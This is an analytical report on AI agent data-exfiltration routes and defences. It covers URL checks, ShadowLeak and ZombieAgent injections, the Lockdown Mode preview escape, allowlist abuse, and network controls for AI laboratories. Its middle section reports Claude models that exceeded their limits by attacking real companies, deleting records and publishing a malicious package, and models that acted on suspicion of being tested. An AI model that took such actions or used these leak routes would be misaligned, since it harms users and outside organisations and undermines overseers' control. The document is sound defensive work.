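
OpenAI considered letting agents open only well-known sites, but many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Newsletter links, for example, often go through a service that counts clicks before forwarding the reader to the article. If a check looks only at the first domain, a request can start at a trusted site and end at an untrusted server. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, reports that this weakness undermined an earlier version of OpenAI's check, which relied partly on whether a domain was trusted.

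Redirects resemble the permitted services that fetched outside pages for Microsoft 365 Copilot, because in both cases the approved domain isn't the final destination. Checking the exact address offers more protection than checking only the domain, because an agent can't add data to a forwarding link without changing it, and the changed link wouldn't be in the index. The agent could still follow an unchanged link, but whoever set up the redirect chose its destination without seeing the user's data.

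OpenAI also objects that people visit far more sites than a short list can hold, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages and users would learn to click through them. Developers of code editors have the same problem when they ask programmers to approve every edit.

OpenAI's rule can also end in a warning, so it doesn't avoid this problem entirely. Warnings should be rarer, because a crawler's index includes many more pages than a list of reputable sites could. But OpenAI's post has no figures for how often they appear or how often people open the link anyway. ChatGPT can look for another source first, which helps because the user then has no decision to make.

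Anthropic's rule for Claude's web fetch tool also depends on where an exact address came from, though it permits far fewer addresses than a crawler's index would. Willison describes such rules as deterministic. Ordinary code enforces them, so instructions on a web page can't bypass them by manipulating the model.

### From the first image leaks to the published rule

OpenAI took almost three years to reach this design. Rehberger reported the image leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and the same problem in ChatGPT to OpenAI a day later. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat with a CSP that allowed images from only a few of its own domains. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* dates the fix to 15 June 2023, when Microsoft told Rehberger about it, though Rehberger's 2026 post puts it in May. OpenAI first answered "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM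 apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

OpenAI added its first URL check in December 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger welcomed the check but could not work out its criteria. It approved some images on Rehberger's test site and rejected others that looked equivalent. The check ran only when the ChatGPT web app called it, so OpenAI had to add the call separately to every other app. Rehberger recommended moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would protect all the apps.

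The risk grew when ChatGPT gained access to people's mailboxes. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware reported a flaw it called ShadowLeak in Deep Research, an agent that searches the web or a user's email and writes a report. If the mailbox contained a hostile email, asking the agent to summarise the day's messages could lead it to put personal details in a web address and send them to an outside server. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware had not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

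After ShadowLeak, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it had received them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. This stopped the agent from adding data to a link. The rule did not restrict who could write the link, so ChatGPT could still open one from a stranger's email.

Radware's Zvika Babo reported in September 2025 that data could still leak under the new rule, and named the attack ZombieAgent. Radware (2026) adds that an attacker could plant instructions in the agent's long-term memory so that it kept collecting information in later conversations. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates OpenAI's patch to 16 December.

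In both of Radware's cases the requests left from OpenAI's cloud, out of reach of a customer's own firewall and logs.

Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) reports that after the December patch, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index. Particle News' *Radware's ZombieAgent Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* also reports an exception for links the user had supplied directly. On 28 January 2026, 20 days after Radware published ZombieAgent, OpenAI described the general rule, which applies to any address an agent is about to load, not only links from email.

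### What the check guarantees

OpenAI guarantees only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself when it fetches something. The guarantee is limited to quiet leaks because a user can still read the warning and approve a URL that contains private data.

Whoever runs a site can still learn a little from which of the permitted addresses an agent visits. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this, according to Embrace The Red. This would be a poor way to steal a long contract, but it could reveal a very short secret.

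To reduce it further, Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it when the agent requests the page again, or refuse to load the same address more than once in a session. Either way, the site's owner would see fewer visits and learn less. Users would hardly notice, since most pages don't change within a few minutes. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already did this. Tenable noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT answered questions about a page it had already opened without loading it again, so some of this protection may already exist.

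In 2023 Rehberger also recommended limiting each answer to one or a few images, and pointed out that a central check gives OpenAI a log it can search for unusual patterns of requests. OpenAI might use the log to catch a slow leak before much data had left, though it couldn't recover data already sent.

A more ordinary risk is that some part of ChatGPT won't use the check. Drawing on experience in security, Rehberger warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about it. OpenAI left the earlier version out of its macOS and iOS apps. The check protects users only if OpenAI's engineers apply it to every feature that can load an address, including features they add later.

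### What other defences have to cover

The URL check doesn't stop an agent from obeying hostile text. Anyone can publish a page for a crawler to find, so a page at a public address may make false claims or contain instructions aimed at the agent. OpenAI acknowledges this and relies on other measures, such as training its models to resist prompt injection and monitoring for attacks.

ChatGPT has also used a separate model to read web pages. According to Tenable, this model had no access to the user's memories or conversation, so an attacker who hijacked it through a hostile page would find nothing private to steal. However, the researchers showed that instructions could pass from it to the main model. Separating the models was still worthwhile because it added a barrier for attackers, but it didn't remove the need to control outgoing requests.

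A check on web addresses also can't prevent every kind of outside contact. It would not have stopped the DNS lookups that Check Point Research found leaving ChatGPT's code sandbox, and it can't stop a messaging app from fetching a link preview.

*The Framing Gap*, a study of indirect prompt injection published in August 2026, is the best available test of these layers together. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while the model OpenAI sells to developers, used directly, leaked in up to 100% of trials. The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT and did not try to identify which safeguard prevented the leaks. The result therefore supports ChatGPT's defences as a whole but not the URL check in particular.

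Forty-eight trials are also too few to rule out occasional leaks. A product that leaked 6% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no leaks in 48 trials.

The same study shows why relying on the model's instructions is risky. Telling a model to keep a secret confidential "in any form" cut its leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but listing specific forbidden behaviours without that broad clause resulted in a rate of 48.8%. A developer could easily write the weaker instruction, believing it to be more precise. The URL check's result does not depend on how the developer words the model's instructions.

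### What the check costs users

The rule should rarely get in users' way when they read news articles and reference pages, because a crawler will have seen most of them. It will get in the way more often with pages that are new or made for one person. A railway site may create a new address for every combination of stations and dates, and a colleague may share a document through a private link that no crawler should find. Sites that block crawlers would presumably be missing from the index as well.

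ChatGPT then has to find another source or ask the user. This is a minor nuisance for someone who wants a summary of a topic, but it could be a serious obstacle for an agent that books travel or searches a shop's catalogue, because much of that work uses newly generated web addresses. People are also most likely to give an agent private details for these tasks.

Few smaller developers can afford to crawl the web, but they could get much of the benefit by taking Anthropic's approach and accepting only addresses that a user or a search service has supplied. A company whose agent needs just a few dozen pages could list their exact addresses.

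### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a stricter setting for people who would give up more convenience for security. OpenAI announced it for enterprise, education and healthcare plans in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* on 13 February 2026. It began extending the setting to personal accounts on 4 June, so some news reports give June as the launch date. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which is meant for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

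The restrictions in the table come from OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, its help page for the setting.

| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Both are off |
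| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't give the code it generates access to the network |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them; users can still upload their own |
| Connected apps | On personal and small business accounts, the mode blocks live access and changes that conflict with its protections; in managed workspaces, an administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow |
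| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Nothing changes; it keeps whatever network access it had |

Reading stored pages protects better against leaks than the URL check. When ChatGPT reads a copy inside OpenAI's network, it doesn't contact any outside site, so nobody can learn anything from which page the agent chose. The copy might still contain hostile instructions, but the agent couldn't send anything out by browsing.

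Like the URL check, these restrictions are deterministic. Willison (2026) thought the setting looked "really good". Its existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings leave some risk. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry hasn't fully dealt with the dangers of some network features, and it now labels those features "Elevated Risk" in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex.

Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT does not restrict Codex, and a programmer has to limit Codex's network access separately, so users could easily overestimate what the mode covers. On personal and small business accounts, a user can turn the mode off for a single chat. This is convenient for harmless questions, but a user in a hurry may do it in a chat that contains confidential files.

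Connected apps are harder to judge, and OpenAI leaves much of the judging to administrators. It advises them not to let even a trusted app make changes unless they can confirm that outsiders won't see the effects. This is good advice, but hard to follow. For example, an administrator would have to know about link previews to realise that letting an agent post in a private Slack channel is risky.

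### The HTML preview flaw

ChatGPT can display code from its answers as a web page, using a feature called HTML preview. This code can be malicious, so OpenAI ran the preview in a sandbox that blocked access to the app's stored data and required the user's consent before the page contacted outside servers. Check Point found that a page could escape this sandbox even with Lockdown Mode on.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the flaw could expose a user's chats, and in the desktop app could do so without a click. An attacker could also have shown the victim a fake ChatGPT update and offered malware as a download. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point disclosed it in November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* confirms that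 OpenAI fixed it on its own servers.

HTML preview was not on OpenAI's list of restricted features, and still wasn't in early December. Lockdown Mode therefore relied on the preview's own sandbox, and when that failed, nothing else stopped the request. OpenAI had said it would disable features entirely when it couldn't give strong guarantees about them, so it should probably have disabled HTML preview too. People who handle sensitive data could do without seeing a generated page in the chat, just as they already do without live browsing.

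About a week before Check Point's disclosure, Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the same sandbox that could let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared conversation and clicked the preview. Microsoft 365 Copilot's preview of agent-written pages had also leaked data. No one has published a leak through OpenAI's sandbox since it was repaired, and OpenAI may reasonably believe it is now good enough. Given the earlier flaws, though, it would be safer to keep the feature off in a mode meant for people at high risk.

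The design of Lockdown Mode also made such an oversight more likely. It restricts only a list of known features, so OpenAI's engineers have to recognise every feature that could reach the network. A default-deny rule for the whole app would break some features at first, but users would report those failures, whereas a feature missing from the list can leak data without anyone noticing.

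## Compromised agents and misaligned agents

In the product leaks from EchoLeak to ZombieAgent, an outsider got the agent to send data. A misaligned agent could use the same routes for its own reasons, but many of the conditions an outsider's attack depends on would be different.

### What changes without an outsider

An outsider's motive is usually easy to guess, because passwords and customer records are worth money. A misaligned agent's goals are harder to guess, and it may not have a secret plan. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a small group of customers. The model occasionally ignored instructions and common-sense norms to get past technical obstacles, but Anthropic saw no sign of a consistent hidden goal behind this. Such an agent seems more likely to use a password it shouldn't use than to send secrets away. It could still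 leak data as a by-product, for instance by including confidential code in a question to an outside service.

The two kinds of agent also differ in what they know about their surroundings. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak wrote their email without seeing the mailbox it would reach. But outsiders can get the same product and practice on it until an attack works, as the Cato researchers did with Copilot.

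An agent inside an AI laboratory can read the code and settings around it, but it has few chances to practise evading its controls. Anthropic thought its model Mythos Preview was unlikely to defeat the programs that review its activity afterwards, because the model knew little about them and got no feedback on its attempts. That argument holds only while the agent can't get details of those programs. Anthropic also increasingly uses the model to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and acknowledges that this is reassuring only if the model isn't deliberately doing a poor job.

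Hostile text usually stops affecting an agent once it leaves the model's input, unless the instructions reach the agent's long-term memory, as in ZombieAgent. An aim acquired in training could be present in every copy of the model, and starting a new conversation wouldn't remove it. The copies would still find it hard to cooperate because they don't automatically share plans. Anthropic expects that if a large amount of unusual information spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, an employee or researcher would probably come across some of it.

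A misaligned agent needs somewhere to send the data, but it may be able to set up a destination itself. Anthropic reports that during a test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 got an email address and opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The account was for publishing software, but many online accounts can also store data. An allowlist that includes sites where anyone can register may therefore let a misaligned agent send out what it has read.

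### Sorting defences by motive

| Defence | Against a compromised agent | Against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for injected text | Stops some attacks | No effect, because there is no hostile text |
| Tracing requests back to untrusted text | Could stop leaks that the text caused | Would let the agent's own requests through |
| Reading the agent's reasoning | Helps if the reasoning mentions the outsider's instructions | Helps if the reasoning reveals the aim |
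| Human approval | Works if the person notices the problem | Works if the person notices the problem |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what can leak | Limit what can leak |
| Restrictions on destinations | Stop requests to places not on the list | Stop requests to places not on the list |
| Limits on volume | Slow large transfers | Slow large transfers |

*Silent Egress* proposes tracing, which blocks an outgoing request only if untrusted text has influenced it. Tracing is the easiest of these controls to misjudge because it looks like a control on all outgoing requests. If a misaligned agent sent a key to a stranger's server without reading anything hostile, the software would label the request as trusted.

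Human approval can serve as a check whatever the agent's motive, but people often approve too readily. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well have been harmless, but Anthropic describes the same decline in attention that Microsoft warns about.

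Restrictions on which destinations an agent can contact work against both compromised and misaligned agents only if the agent can't change them. An assistant that reads email rarely has control over the company's firewall, but a laboratory might ask an agent to maintain the systems that enforce its network rules. Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, which seems a sensible minimum.

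The software that enforces a restriction can also have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

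### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player retrieves hidden data from a practice machine. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

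In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In both cases the model was taking data from outside organizations. A laboratory's limit on outbound volume might not have caught this, because the large transfers were inbound.

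Anthropic found no evidence that the agents pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise, cooperated with each other or tried to evade oversight. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which models explained away signs that the systems were real. The models were therefore misaligned in a narrow sense, because their developers had set the task but had not intended them to attack real companies to complete it. The incidents provide little evidence of hidden aims, but they show that an agent can do serious harm over the internet without them.

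Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That rate is high, but the test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, asked it to attack a simulated network and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring.

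Anthropic had trouble finding all of its own incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, but missed a set that included a break-in from January 2026. Anthropic found the break-in only after assembling more transcripts in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review those. The review found no other cases as severe.

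A network alarm could have exposed the problem much sooner. If an environment is supposed to have no internet access, any outside connection means something is wrong, and nobody has to work out what the model intended. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so staff might have been able to stop them in time.

A program that judges a model's reasoning is easier to mislead. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

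### Rates in weakened sandboxes

Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes for Mythos 5.2 in controlled tests, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Anthropic also examines what models do after they escape, because a model that escapes doesn't always misuse what it finds outside.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Reaching outside can be enough to leak data, because the request itself can carry it.

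Simple measures reduced how often the models reached outside by up to 96%. One measure O'Rahilly and Kaviani discuss is telling the model about the sandbox and its rules. This should help with a model that oversteps through carelessness or confusion. It would help much less with a model that intended to get out, and might even give it useful information.

The rates also vary greatly with the scenario. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. None of these percentages is an estimate of how often a model would misbehave in ordinary office work, because the researchers chose situations likely to provoke misbehavior.

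### Models that suspect a test

In a UK AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse in real use, so tests could underestimate the rate of misbehavior.

Models that suspect they are in a test can also take harmful actions more often. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model might do something in an exercise that it would refuse to do to a real company. The 96% figure therefore makes the sandbox results less certain, but it doesn't show whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

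A model can also consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audits measure the effect on behavior more closely. Awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse. The criticism is fair, since readers need to know the direction of the effect to adjust the results.

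Anthropic had offered some evidence on this for Mythos Preview, whose risky behaviour did not increase when researchers steered it towards treating scenarios as real. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in only about 29% of transcripts. The percentages come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but a result for Mythos Preview may not hold for a model that suspects tests more often.

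Monitoring models during real work would avoid part of this problem, but that is becoming harder too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. This strengthens the case for restricting which destinations an agent can connect to, since a firewall blocks unapproved connections whatever the model believes or writes in its reasoning.

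### METR's review

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

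They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

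Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists as a limitation that models may be better at acting covertly, and more aware of tests, than the company believes. In April, Anthropic had considered whether Mythos Preview might copy itself out of the company. It judged that the security of its model weights, its other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring together gave only weak protection. It put more weight on the model probably having no inclination to escape and on the limited harm an escaped copy could do.

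Limited capability is a poor long-term protection because AI laboratories are working to make models more capable. METR's agreement is therefore much less reassuring about the successors of the models it considered than about those models themselves.

### Implicit requests by an agent acting alone

The models in Anthropic's four incidents connected to outside systems directly rather than through a software feature. The OpenAI research agent, which according to CircleID reached an outside chatbot through DNS, is a closer parallel to the product leaks. No outsider seems to have steered it, and anything it wrote to the chatbot left the sandbox. But an agent that gets around a limit on internet access isn't necessarily trying to leak a secret.

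Published cases are a poor guide to how often agents leak data for their own reasons. Researchers find leaks in products by planting hostile text and watching a server they control. If an agent acted alone, nobody outside the laboratory would know which server to watch. Even the laboratory might have no network record of the request if a messaging company's server had made it. A lack of published cases could at most suggest that conspicuous leaks are rare.

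Transcripts are a better place to look for leaks because the agent has to write the link, so the address should appear there even when another company's server fetches it. A laboratory that searched its transcripts for unfamiliar domains could find some leaks that never crossed its firewall. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is fairly good evidence that severe break-ins were uncommon in its tests and training, but a single link containing a key would be much easier to overlook than an attack lasting many hours.

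## Which network controls close which route in an AI laboratory

Network rules can block many leaks before anyone has to look for them in a transcript, but a rule that suits one part of a laboratory's network could stop all work in another. For example, a laboratory might have three zones. In the first, staff use laptops with email, a chat app, code editors and AI assistants. In the second, agents do research and coding tasks in sandboxes on the laboratory's servers. The third holds the model weights on clusters, which are large groups of connected computers that train and run models.

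### What each zone needs

Laptops need more of these automatic network features than any other machines in the laboratory. Staff visit websites that nobody could list in advance, so their browsers have to load images and look up unfamiliar domain names. Programmers also benefit from automatic schema downloads, though the laboratory could keep local copies of the common schemas. Link previews are only a convenience.

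A coding agent needs software packages, the project's code, a connection to the model that runs it, and DNS lookups for those few services. Nobody reads chat messages inside a sandbox, so the agent doesn't need link previews or pictures in answers. A research agent that looks for new papers needs the web, which makes it much harder to restrict.

A training job on a cluster reads data from internal storage and writes weights and logs back to it. It has to look up internal names, but it doesn't need images, previews or schemas from outside. The laboratory can therefore forbid all implicit requests from the cluster to the internet.

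The separation fails if people or agents copy secrets across it. For example, an engineer might copy a storage key from a cluster into an agent's sandbox, where the rules are weaker.

### Default-deny rules

A default-deny rule works best when it is enforced outside the machine it restricts, because an agent that gained full control of the machine could otherwise change the rule. A cluster's rules belong in the firewalls at the edge of its network, and a sandbox's on the server that hosts it.

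On a laptop, blocking every unlisted site would stop ordinary browsing, so the laboratory has to restrict the agent rather than the whole machine. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that does this and denies network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits also cover any scripts and programs that the agent's commands start. According to Anthropic, the sandbox also cut permission prompts by 84%, so programmers were interrupted less often.

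In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access were reliable in this case. The request came from the user, so the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect.

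Restricting the agent doesn't restrict the programs around it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the risk of a program outside the sandbox reading files that the agent wrote. An editor that fetches schemas is one such program, so it needs its own restriction.

Administrators also have to test their rules. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (November 2026) describes a Linux setting that was supposed to cut off the network but silently let everything through. The guide also reports that agents running Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model contacted made-up Alibaba Cloud addresses, for reasons nobody outside the company knows. A working default-deny rule would have blocked those connections whatever the reason.

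### Proxies

A default-deny rule often allows connections only to a proxy, a server that makes outside connections for other programs. When a program requests a site, the proxy connects only if the site's name is on its allowlist. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't easily alter it.

A simple proxy checks only the domain. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can confirm that an agent is contacting GitHub but can't identify the account that will receive the data. Anthropic acknowledged in its Claude Code documentation that the filter restricts domains but does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

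A more thorough proxy decrypts each request, reads the full address and any credentials, and encrypts the request again before sending it on. Every machine in the zone has to trust the proxy's digital certificate, and some programs don't work with this kind of proxy. The proxy can also read every password sent through it, so the laboratory has to guard it closely.

The filter itself can have flaws. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security start-up AIR found a weakness involving certificates in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. The weakness could let an agent send data outside the approved networks.

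### Permitted sites that strangers can use

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. Its network allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. PromptArmor found that a hijacked agent could use this API to upload a user's files to an outsider's Anthropic account, as Willison described in January 2026.

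The data went only to servers that Anthropic controlled, so a trustworthy owner doesn't prevent a leak if strangers can have accounts on the same service. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function available there.

Anthropic fixed the leak with a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which accepts only requests carrying the token issued to that machine. The proxy has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's. This is a sound remedy for a hijacked agent that follows an outsider's instructions, but it may be weaker against an agent that gains full control of the virtual machine, because that agent might be able to interfere with the proxy.

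Anthropic also found that established isolation software held up across its products, while the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. A laboratory that writes its own proxy should expect similar mistakes.

Many popular allowlist entries have the same weakness, including GitHub and the Google documents site that Superhuman permitted. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) notes that anyone with a free account can also publish on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. A rule that permits every address under a cloud company's domain also permits addresses that any customer of that company can register.

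PromptArmor recommends approving the exact server an agent needs and keeping the list as short as possible. Before approving a site, an administrator should ask whether an outsider could collect data there through their own account, form or address.

Ready-made allowlists tend to be much broader. Docker's *Policies* describes a sandbox that blocks web traffic by default but has a "Balanced" preset that permits AI services, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services. AWS's long list for its coding agent Kiro includes npm and two public schema hosts. These lists are reasonable for everyday programming, because an agent with a very short list would keep failing at routine tasks, but they are too permissive for an agent that can read a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

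### Google Antigravity's default list

Antigravity's agent can open web pages in a browser, and an allowlist limits which pages it can open without asking. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed that a hijacked agent could leak passwords and code through a public request-logging site on the default list. Programmers use such sites to test their software, which may be why Google included it.

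PromptArmor did not report the problem to Google privately, because Antigravity already warned new users about data exfiltration. PromptArmor considered the warning inadequate, since the product encourages people to run several agents in the background without watching them. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, noted that Google listed such leaks as known issues it was working to fix.

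Removing the site from the list would have left other routes open. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, data could also leak through images or a separate tool for reading web pages. Google had licensed Antigravity's code from another editor, Windsurf, and Rehberger had reported both flaws to Windsurf in May 2025.

By May 2026, Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* described the default list as an option users could choose during setup. The browser also checks each site against a list of dangerous sites on Google's servers, which overrides the user's list. If the agent tries to open an unlisted site, the user sees an "always allow" button, so one hasty click can permanently open a route for data to leave.

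It is unclear whether the logging site is still on the default list. Agentpedia's unofficial *Antigravity Security Guide* reported in March 2026 that it was, and that Google classed a leak through it as intended behaviour. Google does not appear to have confirmed since then that the site has been removed. A laboratory that uses Antigravity should check the list on its own machines.

Google has added other protections, including a Secure Mode that limits commands and network access. CyberScoop reports that researchers found a way for an attacker to run code despite this mode, and Google patched the flaw on 28 February 2026.

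According to Google's documentation, as reported by Agentpedia, Antigravity's permissions for reading web addresses also determine which domains the terminal sandbox can contact. Users may not expect this. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a post on Google's developer forum, x43 complained about constant permission requests, and a reply suggested permitting all web addresses. Anyone who followed that advice could have opened the sandbox to every site. A laboratory can prevent this by enforcing its own list of allowed domains at a proxy that individual programmers can't change.

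### Internal copies of software packages

A laboratory can keep public package collections off the allowlist by running its own server with copies of approved packages. If agents can download from this server but not upload to it, they can't use it to publish stolen data.

A package proxy is more convenient because it fetches missing packages from the internet when an agent requests them. But this makes it, like a DNS resolver, a trusted machine that contacts outside servers at an agent's request. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) reports that GitLab analysed an incident in which an AI model escaped its sandbox by exploiting a permitted package proxy.

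For sensitive work, it would be safer to fill the server with packages in advance from a separate machine that accepts no requests from agents. An agent that needed a new package would then have to wait for someone to add it, which could be a nuisance in fast-moving research.

### Credentials and logs

Giving credentials a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a leaked one. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with narrow permissions for a single session, and Anthropic can cancel that token without cancelling the user's own access. The user's main credentials stay outside the virtual machine, so code running inside the machine can't leak them.

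InfoQ (2025) describes a related arrangement in the web version of Claude Code, where a custom proxy handles exchanges with git, which programmers use to store and share code. Willison recommends that any cloud credentials a coding agent can read belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

An expiry time on a key offers little protection against an outsider who uses the key within minutes. A laboratory can also set the storage that holds its model weights to refuse connections from outside the cluster's network, so that an outsider with a leaked key would still need access to that network.

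Logs help find leaks that other controls miss, but strong isolation can make logs harder to collect. When companies asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, Anthropic explained that the isolation that confines Claude also blocks that software. Administrators can export event logs afterwards but can't use them to watch events live.

A log of permitted traffic can also look normal during a theft. In the Cowork leak, it would have shown a successful upload to an approved domain, and would have revealed the theft only if it also identified the account that received the files. Logs of refused connections are easier to use, particularly on a cluster, where any attempt to reach a public website is unusual.

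### Requests from an outside vendor's servers

None of these network controls can block or record a request that starts in another company's data centre, for example when Slack fetches a link preview or Microsoft processes a file that Copilot generated.

The laboratory can still decide what the vendor receives. It could have agents post through an internal relay, a small program that removes links or turns off previews in every message. The sandbox's allowlist would include the relay but not Slack, so agents could post only through the relay. The laboratory can also restrict which files an assistant like Copilot may read, and can keep documents about weights and access keys out of the vendor's cloud.

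The rest depends on the vendor. A contract can require the vendor to keep logs and share them after an incident, but this wouldn't stop the leak.

### Matching controls to routes

In the table, "fix" means a vendor adopted the control after a leak, and "test" means researchers tried it or found its limits. "Inference" means the entry is based on how the route works, not on a published test of that route.

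| Route | What closes it | What narrows it | What only records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | Not displaying outside images (fix) | A CSP with a short allowlist (test) | Logs from a proxy that decrypts laptop traffic (inference) |
| Link preview | Turning previews off in every message (test) | Limiting which agents can post (inference) | Saved copies of agents' messages (inference) |
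| Schema fetching | Turning schema downloads off (fix) | A list of trusted schema domains (inference) | Proxy logs for the machine running the editor (inference) |
| DNS lookup | A resolver that answers only safe, approved names (test) | Limiting what the sandbox can read (inference) | DNS query logs (inference) |
| HTML preview | Turning the preview off (inference) | Repairing the preview's own sandbox (fix) | Logs from a proxy that decrypts laptop traffic (inference) |
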